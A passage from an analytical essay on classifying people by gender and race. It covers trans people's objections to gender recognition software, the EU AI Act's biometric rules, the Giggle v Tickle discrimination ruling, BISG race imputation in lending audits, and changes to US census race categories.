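Keyes, who is trans, warns readers not to take the paper as "the trans view". In the same year, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 other trans people by phone, for about 85 minutes on average, for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018). Three of the 13 worked in technology. The interviewers described possible uses of gender recognition in marketing, security and robots, choosing examples that were not obviously good or bad.

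All 13 participants had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to the people the software would classify. Some rejected the premise that anyone can tell a person's gender from their appearance. One of the technologists said that adding more categories would not help, because appearance doesn't indicate gender accurately enough. Several objected that the software would classify them without their consent. One recalled an electronic billboard that crashed and revealed a program that had been estimating the age and gender of passers-by.

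The participants disagreed about whether being misgendered by a machine would hurt more than being misgendered by a person. Seven expected it to be worse, three about the same and three less bad. Those who expected it to be worse said that computers seem objective, so the label would feel like a verdict, and that they could correct a person on the spot but not a machine. It would also add to the misgendering they already experienced from people. One of the three who expected it to hurt less said she would just think, "Oh, this machine is stupid".

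The participants were predicting their reactions, because the software did not classify anyone during the study. There were only thirteen of them, recruited through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centres, so the study also can't show how common each view is. But it does cover misgendering by software, which surveys of misgendering by people could not, and it suggests that trans people would react to the same label in quite different ways.

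When the interviewers asked what designers should do, one participant said that technology should "just ask" for pronouns. Another thought a robot didn't even need pronouns, since it could ask her name and use that when offering her a cup of coffee.

Hamidi and colleagues don't go as far as Keyes, and write that they are "not necessarily arguing for the elimination of gender recognition". They recommend leaving gender out where a system doesn't need it. Where it does, they recommend telling people that the system will classify them, letting them decline, and letting them define and edit their own gender. These conditions would rule out a good deal of gender recognition, because systems such as a shop's security camera can't easily let each person decline.

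### The argument from history

In *Auto-essentialization*, Scheuerman and colleagues object to the two categories themselves. They argue that European colonial governments imposed a strict division into men and women on societies that had recognised other genders. In India, for example, British officials worked toward the gradual "extinction" of the hijras, a community outside that division. Scientists of the colonial period also measured faces and skulls to rank races. Scheuerman and colleagues see gender recognition as continuing both projects, because it looks for an essence of male and female in the measurements of a face.

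On this view, the companies that improved their software after *Gender Shades* fixed the wrong problem, because more accurate labels for Black women still depend on the assumption that a face shows a person's gender. Scheuerman and colleagues describe this as a trap for researchers from marginalised groups, who have to help improve such tools to be heard by the companies that sell them.

A 1992 program measured 16 facial features, such as eyebrow thickness and nose width, and labelled 87.5% of new faces correctly. Scheuerman and colleagues cite this result as part of their evidence that facial features don't map onto a male/female binary. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a crude program trained mostly on white undergraduates could fail for many reasons, and later software made far fewer errors.

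The history is more convincing as a reason to distrust governments and companies that sort people by their faces than as a case against all such sorting, because a practice with a bad origin can still have an acceptable use. Scheuerman and colleagues seem to allow for this, leaving open whether tightly limited projects, run outside armies and corporations to increase equity for marginalised groups, could avoid some of the problems.

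### Objections from people who want the label

People often judge each other's gender at sight, and hardly anyone proposes to stop them. A defender of Keyes can reply that a stranger's guess usually stays between two people and is easy to correct, while a company can make the same guess about millions of pictures and keep the results. This reply is good when the results are stored in a database, but weaker when software describes a single picture to a single person.

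Dropping gender labels from an app that describes photos to blind people gives them less information than sighted people get from the same picture. A sighted person looking at a friend's holiday photo may see a woman and two men, while a blind person using the app hears only "three people". The app could instead describe what is visible, such as a beard or a green dress, and take names and pronouns from captions that the people in the photo wrote. The listener could then draw their own conclusion from much the same evidence as a sighted viewer.

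This reply has a drawback, because descriptions take longer to hear than a single word, and someone going through a hundred photos may not want them. "Appears to be a woman" is a possible compromise, although Dong and Wang would probably still call it presumptuous. A complete ban is harder to defend for this use of gender labels than for any other, because the listener needs the information for an ordinary purpose and nobody stores the label or uses it to make a decision.

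Keyes objects to systems that define people's gender without their consent. Trans people who use classifiers to check how others see them are a weak counterexample, because they consent when they submit their own photographs. Whether the practice is good for them is a separate question. However, someone has to build and sell the classifier before they can use it, and the same product will also work on photographs of people who never consented.

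Other objectors want to use predicted gender to measure discrimination, and their case depends on statistics about groups rather than labels for individuals.

### Where companies have stopped

Google came closest to Keyes's position. In February 2020, it told developers that its image-labelling service would return "person" instead of "man" or "woman", saying that appearance doesn't reveal someone's gender. It did not say that labelling people by gender would be wrong even if the labels were correct.

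A few months later, IBM's chief executive told members of the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. The company cited concerns about mass surveillance and racial profiling, so it dropped gender labels only as part of a larger withdrawal.

Microsoft followed in June 2022, announcing that its face service would stop inferring emotions, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost these functions at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. For emotions, Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what an emotion is and how it shows in a face. For the functions as a group, it warned of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. The only exception was for controlled accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, Microsoft's app that describes the surroundings to blind people.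 This is a sensible way to handle the hardest objection, since it keeps the descriptions for blind users without selling the labels to other customers.

Ferreira and Valença found that Amazon and Face++ still sold gender labels in July 2026. One technologist had told Hamidi and colleagues that "there will always be someone willing to deploy it". The capability also remains after a company withdraws its product, because a vision-language model accepts any list of written labels. A programmer can type in "man" and "woman" and recreate the product that Google dropped.

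### What the EU's AI Act bans

A law could bind every seller, and the European Union's AI Act contains a ban that people could easily take to cover gender. Article 5(1)(g) has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits companies and public bodies from selling or using systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as an image of the face, in order to deduce or infer any of the following:

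- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

The list does not include gender, sex, gender identity or age. "Sex life" refers to sexual behaviour, so it doesn't cover gender. The omission appears deliberate, because the Act's introductory recitals give sex as the first example of a category that a biometric system might assign. Article 5(1)(g) therefore bars a company in the EU from selling software that guesses from people's faces whether they are gay, but not from selling software that labels them as men or women.

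The ban has exceptions even for the listed traits. It doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer may sort training pictures by race to check that the set is balanced. It also doesn't cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

Gender recognition does fall under the Act's weaker rules. Under Article 50(3), which applies from 2 August 2026, anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system must inform the people exposed to it, except in some lawful uses against crime. A shop that estimates its customers' gender by camera would have to tell them. This meets the first of Hamidi and colleagues' conditions, but customers gain no right to decline and stay in the shop. The rule also does not cover features that are ancillary to another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. One example in the recitals is a filter that lets shoppers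 preview a product on themselves.

Whether gender recognition also counts as "high-risk" is less clear. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Sex seems to be a protected attribute, since EU law prohibits sex discrimination. But a recital describes the same entry more narrowly, referring to the special categories in the EU's data protection law, which include neither sex nor gender. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law but not to override it, so the broader reading is probably right, though a seller could contest it.

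Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep documentation, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so they may start later. The Act regulates how carefully a company classifies people by gender, but it does not forbid the practice or the use of only two labels.

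### Giggle for Girls v Tickle

In the dispute over the women-only app Giggle, a human overseeing the system made the decision that a court later found unlawful, even though human oversight is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes.

Sall Grover founded Giggle in 2020 as a safe online space for women. New users uploaded a selfie, which face-analysis software checked. Roxanne Tickle, whose sex at birth was recorded as male, had undergone surgery and held an updated Queensland birth certificate that records her as female. She registered in early 2021, and the software accepted her selfie. Grover later looked at the selfie herself and concluded that Tickle was a man, according to Reuters' *Australian court upholds ruling for transgender woman, doubles damages against female-only app* (2026). Tickle lost access in September or early October 2021. She asked to return, but Giggle did not readmit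 her.

Sprintlaw's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, a law firm's summary, states that AI screening admitted Tickle and individual review then excluded her. VGSO's *Full Federal Court hands down landmark decision on gender identity discrimination* (2026), an analysis by the solicitor's office of the state of Victoria, introduces the case as if the face check had led to her exclusion, though it later describes Grover's manual review.

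Tickle complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission in 2021, and when conciliation failed, she went to court. In August 2024, a Federal Court judge found indirect discrimination, which means imposing a condition on everyone that puts one group at a disadvantage. The judge awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars. Grover and her company appealed. Tickle cross-appealed, arguing that they had discriminated directly by treating her worse because of her gender identity.

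The Full Federal Court of Australia decided for Tickle on 15 May 2026. According to the summary in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), Grover and the company directly discriminated against Tickle twice, first by excluding her and then by refusing to readmit her. Both times they acted on her "gender-related appearance" in the selfie. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act includes appearance in its definition of gender identity.

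Much of the case depended on whom the judges compared Tickle with, because direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in the same circumstances. Someone who regards Tickle as a man would compare her with other men and conclude that she was treated no worse, since the app excluded them all. The judges instead compared her with a woman who is not trans, who would have kept her account. According to VGSO, Justice Perry reasoned that comparing Tickle with a man would repeat the discrimination she was complaining about.

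Grover also argued that the app was a "special measure", which the law lets organisations use to favour one sex in order to achieve equality between men and women. The court held that this was not a defence to a claim of gender identity discrimination. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Full Federal Court finds two acts of direct discrimination* (2026) explains that a measure that helps people who face discrimination on one ground does not make it lawful to discriminate on another.

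The judges raised the damages to 20,000 dollars, partly because of aggravating conduct by Grover, which included public commentary on the case. They also ordered Grover and the company to pay up to 100,000 dollars of Tickle's legal costs. Grover then asked the High Court, Australia's highest, to hear a further appeal. The court refused on 10 September 2026 (Nieuwoudt, 2026, *High Court Rejects Sall Grover's Final Appeal In Giggle v Tickle*), so the May ruling stands. It said an appeal had "insufficient prospects of success", as quoted in The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case*.

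The ruling concerns Tickle's exclusion, which the software did not cause. The court did not decide whether gender recognition software is lawful or accurate. A company whose software automatically rejected trans women might well face a similar claim in a new case, because Justice Perry held that someone can discriminate directly without knowing that the other person is trans. The judges also stressed that nobody had argued for any of the Act's general exemptions, that organisations can apply for their own exemption, and that the court's task was to interpret the law, not to judge whether it was desirable.

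The court also did not adopt the self-determination argument, that a person's own statement settles their gender. It made the narrower finding that Grover had treated Tickle worse because of how she looked in a photograph. By Keyes's standard, the process was already wrong when the software let her in, because her place on the app depended on an outside judgment of her face, and a second such judgment was enough to remove her.

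### If the category is sex

Grover says Giggle was always meant to classify sex, not gender identity, and she argued in her appeal that sex is "binary and immutable". On this view, two labels are enough, because non-binary people and people who dislike being asked about their sex still have one. People with intersex features are the difficult case, though defenders of the binary generally regard them as variations within the two sexes, not as a third sex.

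The argument from self-determination is also much weaker here. People may be the authority on their own gender identity, but not on their sex, any more than on their blood group. Keyes's principle settles who may say what a person's gender is, but leaves open whether a women's app should admit people by gender or by sex.

Grover had reasons for choosing sex as the criterion. Scheuerman and colleagues recount that she wrote about her experiences of sexual violence, which led her to create a space without men. A woman who has had similar experiences may care about the sex of the people she meets there, however they identify. The court did not have to address the factual question of whether excluding trans women would make such an app safer.

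Her reading of the word "woman" also has support in law, though not in the Australian courts that heard her case. In April 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that "man", "woman" and "sex" in Britain's Equality Act refer to biological sex. In *Giggle v Tickle, the Federal Court Appeal* (Law and Religion Australia, 2026), the legal academic Neil Foster argues that the Full Court got the law wrong and that parliament should restore a clear definition of sex. The Australian Act currently defines neither "man" nor "woman", and two senior opposition politicians have suggested that they would add a definition of biological sex if they won the next election. Such a definition could change the result of a future case like Tickle's, even if the technology stayed the same.

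Even so, the sex-based view does not support checking faces with software. The services in the 2019 audit labelled most trans women female, so an app that used those services to admit people by birth sex would have let in most trans women. It would also have turned away some women Grover wanted to admit, such as the darker-skinned women whom the services in *Gender Shades* labelled as men. A human reviewer looking at the same selfie can make both mistakes. Checking documents would not have excluded Tickle, as Grover wanted, because her birth certificate says she is female. An app that admits people by sex at birth would have to rely on each user's word or require evidence far more intrusive than a photograph.

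## The case for keeping coarse categories to detect discrimination

A recruiter who prefers men may turn down a non-binary person he perceives as a woman. To study such bias, a researcher needs data on perceived gender, and the coarse labels "man" and "woman" may capture it better than a long list of identities. Dong and Wang extend the argument to street harassment, since men who catcall women also act on perceived gender.

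Nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each. The finding that American women earned 85% of what men earned in 2024, for example, required data on workers' genders. The best way to get such data is to ask, but the law sometimes forbids it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, except for mortgages. This gives a prejudiced lender less information to act on, but it also means that nobody can tell from a car lender's files whether Black customers pay more.

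When demographic data are missing, researchers often fill in predicted values. This is called imputation, and its purpose is to study groups, not to act on individuals.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

A common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of a person's surname in the census and adjusts it for where the person lives. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, uses it to look for discrimination. The formula, from the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), is

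P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The sum covers every group r′ on the list, so the probabilities for all the groups add up to 100%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people named Carter are Black and 60% are white. One Carter lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The total is 1.8, so the probability that this Carter is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67%.

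The method assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. If Black families named Jones clustered in one neighbourhood, the estimate for a Jones living there would be wrong. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a version that adds first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

BISG also makes the closed-set assumption, with six categories. The CFPB tested it on 190,435 mortgage applicants whose race was on record. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean the probabilities matched the recorded answers perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no relation.

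| Group | Reported | BISG estimate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 0.77 |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 0.70 |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 0.81 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 0.83 |
| Multiracial | 741 | 2,612 | 0.05 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 431 | 0.06 |

BISG hardly works for the two smallest groups. It gave 238 of the 248 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants a probability below 10% of belonging to that group. It gave five applicants a probability above 90%, and all five had reported being white. An audit that relied on BISG would probably miss discrimination against Native Americans, even though BISG includes a category for them.

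People with rare surnames are excluded from the analysis because the census list includes only surnames with at least 100 bearers. The CFPB had to discard 12% of its original sample, nearly all for this reason. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), many of the missing surnames belong to minorities.

The CFPB added up probabilities instead of giving each person a label, so two people who each had a 50% chance of being Black added one person to the Black total. Labeling only people whose probability passes a cutoff can protect individuals from doubtful labels, but it makes the count less accurate. With a cutoff of 80%, the agency would have counted 8,314 Hispanic applicants, a quarter fewer than the true number.

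### The car-lending cases

Most Americans who borrow to buy a car do so through the dealer. The lender tells the dealer the lowest interest rate it will accept. The dealer can then add a markup, which few borrowers know exists, and keep part of the extra interest.

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally, one of the largest of these lenders, to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty. The agencies had used BISG to study a year of Ally's contracts, more than 800,000 of them. On average, Black borrowers paid 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers paid 0.20 points more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers paid 0.22 points more. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) puts the average extra cost at over $300 per loan for Black borrowers and over $200 for the other two groups. Ally settled without admitting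 or denying the findings, then denied the allegations in a statement that American Banker reported.

In *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), whose subtitle refers to "CFPB Junk Science", Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee wrote that BISG could identify only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants. Such a figure depends on a cutoff that turns each applicant's probability of being Black into a yes or a no. With an 80% cutoff, BISG identifies 39 of every 100 in the CFPB's own mortgage data. But the agency used no cutoff when it estimated the gaps at Ally, so this criticism largely doesn't apply to its method.

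*Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane 2014), a report for a lenders' trade association, raised a better objection, that BISG overstated the gaps between groups. It compared the interest rates on about 190,000 mortgages twice, first using the borrowers' stated race and then using BISG. By stated race, Black borrowers paid 0.141 percentage points more than white borrowers. By BISG, they appeared to pay 0.264 points more. The Hispanic gap grew from 0.190 to 0.297 points.

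One likely reason is that BISG probabilities reflect neighbourhood as well as race. A white borrower in a mostly Black area gets a fairly high probability of being Black. If everyone in that area pays more, perhaps because credit scores there are lower, the calculation attributes some of the difference to race. Baines and Courchane also found that BISG was worse at identifying Black and Hispanic applicants with higher incomes and credit scores.

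The mortgage result may not fully apply to Ally. The mortgage comparison did not adjust for credit scores, while the CFPB looked only at what dealers added to a rate that already reflected the borrower's risk. Car owners also resemble the general population more than mortgage applicants do, which is why the Chicago Fed's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (2023) describes BISG as well suited to car loans. But the resemblance is imperfect, as Baines and Courchane cite 2012 survey data in which 19% of Black households had no vehicle, compared with 7% of white households.

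The Chicago Fed article describes a later analysis of millions of car loans, which found that Black borrowers paid 0.213 percentage points more in markup. The most common markup was zero for white borrowers and the maximum, usually two points, for Black borrowers. Black customers negotiated almost the same prices for the same cars, so weaker bargaining doesn't seem to explain the gap. This study also used BISG, so BISG's errors could affect it too. The article also cites a test that didn't need BISG. Matched pairs of white and non-white customers went to dealers, who often offered the non-white customers worse rates even though those customers were better qualified.

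All this is good evidence that the gap was real, but its size is much less certain. BISG seems accurate enough for a regulator to decide where to investigate, but less suitable for calculating damages.

Statisticians have since tried to correct the bias. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) assume that a surname has no effect of its own on the outcome after accounting for race, address and other recorded characteristics. Their method cut the error by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The assumption would be doubtful for a lender who judged people by their surnames, although they also propose ways to handle some violations.

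### Illegitimate but valid

Dong and Wang ask whether imputing gender can also be defended. They accept Keyes's objection that software shouldn't decide people's gender for them. They call a prediction illegitimate if it "restricts individuals' agency and capacity to self-determine their gender", which they think every gender prediction does to some degree. Such a prediction should have no authority over the person, so nobody should use it to contradict what the person says. It may still be permissible if a specific purpose justifies it.

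Whether a measurement is valid, meaning that it captures what it is meant to measure, is a separate question from whether using it is justified. Dong and Wang imagine an oppressive state whose algorithm correctly identifies the people the state wants to mistreat. The algorithm's accuracy doesn't give the state any right to use it. Conversely, a prediction that wrongs the people it labels can still correctly measure a gap between groups. Dong and Wang give four examples from employment.

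| Data | To measure the gender pay gap | To measure bias among online recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity that people report themselves | Legitimate and valid | Legitimate but invalid |
| Perceived gender, predicted from online photographs | Illegitimate and invalid | Illegitimate but valid |

The distinction in the table is too sharp. Most people's gender identity matches how others perceive them, so self-reported data would reveal most of the recruiters' bias against women. The choice of data matters mainly for people whose identity and perceived gender differ, who are also the people a prediction is most likely to misgender.

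### Two kinds of sexism

Dong and Wang use a distinction from the trans author Julia Serano to explain what imputation can and can't measure. Traditional sexism favours men and masculinity over women and femininity. Oppositional sexism punishes people for departing from what others expect of their gender, and includes hostility to trans and gay people. A trans woman can face both when people look down on her for being feminine and for being trans.

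Suppose one recruiter rejects a trans woman because he thinks women make poor engineers. Software that labels her female will count her among the rejected women, so her rejection adds to the measured bias against women. A second recruiter would have hired a cisgender woman but rejects her after realising that she is trans. The software counts her the same way, so the results don't show why she was rejected. Any count with two labels includes non-binary applicants in the figures for men and women, so it can't show their outcomes separately.

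In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web that developers use to train AI models. With these labels, they found that the collection linked men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, with crime more often than expected. How often each gender appeared alongside particular words in the captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the collection, which points to the training data as a source of the bias.

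Their gender labels were "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". "Mixed" meant several people of different genders in one picture, and "unclear" meant the picture lacked visible cues. To train the classifier, they mostly kept pictures on which three AI models agreed, which probably removed many androgynous people. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how the collection portrays men and women, but almost none about how it portrays people who look like neither.

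Dong and Wang concede that software could measure some oppositional sexism by recognising people who visibly depart from gender norms. But a program that picks such people out of a crowd would be dangerous if misused. Dong and Wang call for other methods of studying this kind of discrimination, without specifying any.

### When imputation might be justified

Dong and Wang would allow gender imputation only if it brings a benefit that researchers can't get by other reasonable means. Researchers who can link their data to records in which people stated their own gender should do that instead. They should also do as little harm as possible. Correctly measuring a gap doesn't justify imputing gender if the gap is trivial or nobody will act on it.

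They also want the prediction to be narrow. A study of hiring should estimate "perceived gender based on a resume", using labels from people who recruit, and shouldn't treat the result as a fact about the applicant. The software should use what the people making the decision could see, which for a judgment based on appearance includes clothes and hair as well as the face. Researchers should report results only for groups and, as the CFPB did, work with probabilities instead of assigning each person to a single category.

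These conditions are easiest to meet when the images are generated and don't show real people. Image generators tend to draw doctors who look like men and nurses who look like women, and a researcher who wants to measure this has to label each picture by perceived gender. A generated nurse has no gender identity beyond that appearance, so the label can't misgender anyone. Dong and Wang still worry that the practice reinforces stereotypes about what men and women look like.

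Films are a harder case because researchers who use face classifiers to compare men's and women's screen time are labeling real actors. One project added an "androgynous" label but used it both for frames showing several genders and for frames where the software's result was uncertain. The label was a residual category, and its name wrongly suggested that it counted androgynous people. Dong and Wang suggest identifying the actors and looking up their biographies or the descriptions of their characters. That would probably be more accurate, but it replaces gender recognition with facial recognition, which has its own ethical problems.

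### Keeping the labels from other uses

Dong and Wang define imputation by its purpose, so whether a program performs imputation depends on what it is used for. They note that researchers developed BISG to study health care, but an advertiser could use it to target individuals. The CFPB has put its code and census data online for anyone to use. California doesn't record voters' race, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses a newer version of BISG to estimate it for voters in Los Angeles, but a political campaign could run the same calculation to decide which voters to ignore.

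Girrbach and colleagues release their labels and classifier only on request, to people who acknowledge the ethical concerns. This gives the people in the pictures some protection, since a public file of 200 million labels would be easy to misuse. It does less to stop others from using the technique, because the code is public and anyone with a vision-language model can do much the same. An organisation can keep its own predictions safer by calculating the group averages and then deleting the individual results, but it will need those results if it later wants to compensate the people who lost money.

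### From a measurement to a remedy

The Ally settlement had this problem. The CFPB announced that it would identify the victims from loan data, but those data didn't include anyone's race. To pay compensation, someone had to use an estimate about a group to make a decision about a person.

Baines and Courchane wanted everyone who received money to confirm that they belonged to one of the affected groups. They had the lenders' interests in mind, but the proposal also suits people who care about self-determination, because borrowers state their own race. Confirmation can't help a Black borrower whose surname and address give a low probability of being Black, unless the administrator contacts every borrower. Baines and Courchane would have made this problem worse by excluding anyone with a probability below 50% from the calculation of harm.

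Ally could also replace the markups with a system that gave dealers no discretion. This would require no individual labels and would protect even Native American borrowers, whom BISG can hardly detect. Baines and Courchane warned that flat payments to dealers could raise costs for many borrowers, including minority borrowers. Even so, imputation seems best suited to showing that a rule needs fixing when the new rule will apply to everyone.

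Measuring discrimination also doesn't guarantee lasting change. In May 2018 the president signed a congressional resolution cancelling the CFPB's 2013 guidance on discrimination in car lending, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stayed in force.

### The French alternative

France doesn't collect racial statistics or define official racial categories, as part of a policy of treating citizens without regard to race. Many other European countries do much the same. The policy benefits people who don't fit racial categories, because they aren't given a wrong label or made to choose a label on official forms. It also means the state has no list that a later, more hostile government could use to find people by race.

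The drawback is that nobody can measure racial gaps in pay, housing or health directly from official data. Dong and Wang cite research that used parents' country of origin instead, which is a rough substitute. A Black Parisian whose parents were born in Martinique, which is part of France, would count as having French parents. So would the grandchildren of immigrants from Senegal, if their parents were born in France. A white person whose parents were born in colonial Algeria might count as Algerian.

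France can still detect some discrimination without recording anyone's race. Researchers can send employers matching applications under different names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did in a 2004 American experiment. The applicants are invented, so no real person is classified. Such tests can show that employers favour some names, but they can't show how much less a group earns over a lifetime, or whether its members pay more for loans.

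American law follows both approaches, since mortgage lenders record race while car lenders generally may not. The mortgage records allowed the CFPB and its critics to check BISG and discover its errors. Without such records, researchers would still make estimates but would find it much harder to tell how wrong those estimates were. BISG also depends on the census, so a 2026 proposal to drop race from the US census would, if adopted, leave it with increasingly outdated figures.

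## Do revised categories fit better? The record of censuses

The United States has recorded race in every census since 1790, and officials have repeatedly changed the list of categories, the wording and who chooses each person's label. Censuses are therefore the longest available test of whether better categories solve the problem of poor fit. The results are hard to interpret because officials often changed several things at once, sometimes for political reasons.

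### Categories that officials assigned

In 1790, American census takers counted free white people, other free people and slaves. For most of the next 170 years, they usually recorded race by looking. In 1890 they had to distinguish "mulattoes", "quadroons" and "octoroons" by how much Black ancestry each person had, which nobody can determine by looking. The next census dropped "quadroon" and "octoroon". In 1930, census takers had to record anyone with any Black ancestry as "Negro". That census also listed "Mexican" as a race for the first and only time, and counted more than a million people under it. Mexico's government and Mexican American groups protested, and by 1940 the instructions generally treated Mexicans as white again.

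Under the Population Registration Act of 1950, South Africa's apartheid government assigned everyone a race, which determined where they could live, whom they could marry and which school they could attend. The Act defined white people by their appearance and by whether others generally accepted them as white. A "native" was a member of an African "race or tribe". "Coloured" was a residual category for anyone who was neither white nor native, and people in it lost rights that white people had.

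Appearance and acceptance could conflict, and officials improvised tests that the Act did not mention. In the best-known test, they slid a pencil into a person's hair. If it stayed there, they took this as a sign that the person was not white. Bowker and Star's chapter on the system includes the case of Sandra Laing, a dark-skinned girl with two white parents. Her school expelled her in 1966, and officials reclassified her as Coloured. Her father fought the decision, and after parliament changed the law to give more weight to descent, she was classified as white again.

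In the 1980s, hundreds of people a year were still having their official racial classification changed. The officials who heard their cases could correct a label they thought was wrong, but only by choosing another from the same list. The appeals made the system look more careful but did not make its categories fit anyone better. Parliament repealed the Act in 1991.

### Letting people choose, and choose more than one

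The US government mostly stopped assigning race when it began running the census by mail. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, date the full change to 1970, after which people identified their own race and that of others in their household. This fixed many wrong labels, but people still had to choose from the government's list.

That list has followed a common standard since 1977, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The directive named four races: white, Black, American Indian or Alaskan Native, and Asian or Pacific Islander. Hispanic origin was a separate "ethnicity", so a Hispanic person could be of any race. Even on paper, the government had not fully adopted self-identification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026),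 the directive assigned people of mixed background to the category that best matched how their community saw them.

The 1997 revision preferred self-identification but still allowed an observer to choose where observation was "more practical". It split Asians from Pacific Islanders and let people select more than one race. Starr and Pao trace the multiple-race option to a campaign of a few thousand people, led mostly by white women married to Black men, who did not want to pick one race for their children. Civil rights groups feared that a multiracial category would shrink the counts of minorities. As a compromise, officials told people to "mark one or more". For legal purposes, they counted anyone who marked white and one minority race as a member of that minority.

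In 2000, only about 2% of the population marked more than one race. Being able to do so helped them, because the old form had assumed that everyone belonged to exactly one category, but it did not help people whose category was missing from the form.

*Who Is 'Some Other Race,' the Second-Largest Racial Group in Massachusetts?* (Schuster, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 67% of Latino adults regarded being Latino as part of their racial background. The census race question had no Latino option, so many chose the residual category, "Some Other Race". According to figures in the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), 42.7% of Hispanic people were in that category alone in 1990, 42.2% in 2000, 36.7% in 2010 and 42.2% in 2020. The most likely explanation for such large shares over thirty years is that the race question lacked a label that fit them.

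Congress requires the census to include "Some Other Race", a category that is not on OMB's list. It repeated the requirement in 2009 after a proposal to delete the category from the 2010 form.

### How a written answer became a second race

The Census Bureau expected to fix this in 2020 with a single question that listed Hispanic alongside the races. OMB never approved it, so the bureau kept separate questions on race and Hispanic origin and changed how it processed the answers.

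For the first time, the form had a line under "White" and another under "Black or African American" where people could write their origins. The bureau also captured up to 200 characters of each written answer instead of 30 and coded up to six origins instead of two. Written answers to the race question rose from almost 38 million to almost 336 million.

Suppose a woman says she is not Hispanic, ticks "White" and writes "Irish, Argentinian" on the line below. The coding rules work as follows.

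1. She ticked "White", so the bureau records her as white.
2. Its code list links "Irish" to white, so that word adds nothing.
3. The list treats "Argentinian" as a Hispanic origin. No Hispanic origin belongs to any of the official races, so the bureau adds "Some Other Race".
4. She now has two recorded races and counts as multiracial.
5. Because she wrote a Hispanic origin, the bureau also changes her answer about being Hispanic from no to yes.

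The 2010 form had no write-in line under "White", so the same woman would have counted as white and not Hispanic. The table shows how the rules classified some other answers.

| Box ticked | Written origin | Race recorded in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| White | Lebanese | White |
| White | Cherokee | White and American Indian |
| White | South African | White and Black |
| Black | Brazil | Black and Some Other Race |
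| Some Other Race | Jamaican | Black |

Schuster explains that the rules are meant to correct mistaken selections, and they may do so for someone who ticked "White" and overlooked a second box. But they also assume that a person's country of origin indicates their race. Starr and Pao quote a former Census Bureau employee who says that most South Africans in the United States are white.

The Census Bureau's *Over Half a Million People Self-Identified as Brazilian in 2020 Census* reports that 298,856 people gave "Mixed" as their only answer. The bureau could not assign that word to any official race, so it coded the answer as "Some Other Race". It therefore apparently counted these people as having one race, while it could count a white woman with an Argentinian grandmother as having two.

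The U.S. Census Bureau classifies Brazilians as non-Hispanic even if they say they are Hispanic. In its 2020 American Community Survey, an annual survey of a sample of households, it accidentally failed to apply this rule, and 70% of Brazilians appeared as Hispanic, compared with about 3 or 4% in 2019 and 2021. Most Brazilians, it seems, describe themselves as Hispanic, and the bureau normally changes their answers.

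### How much of the multiracial rise was real?

According to the Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country*, the multiracial population rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% to 10.2% of Americans. Counted alone or with another race, "Some Other Race" reached 49.9 million people, 45.3 million of them Hispanic, and overtook "Black or African American" as the second-largest group. The two increases overlap, because people counted as both white and "Some Other Race" made up 17.6 million of the 24.8 million additional multiracial people.

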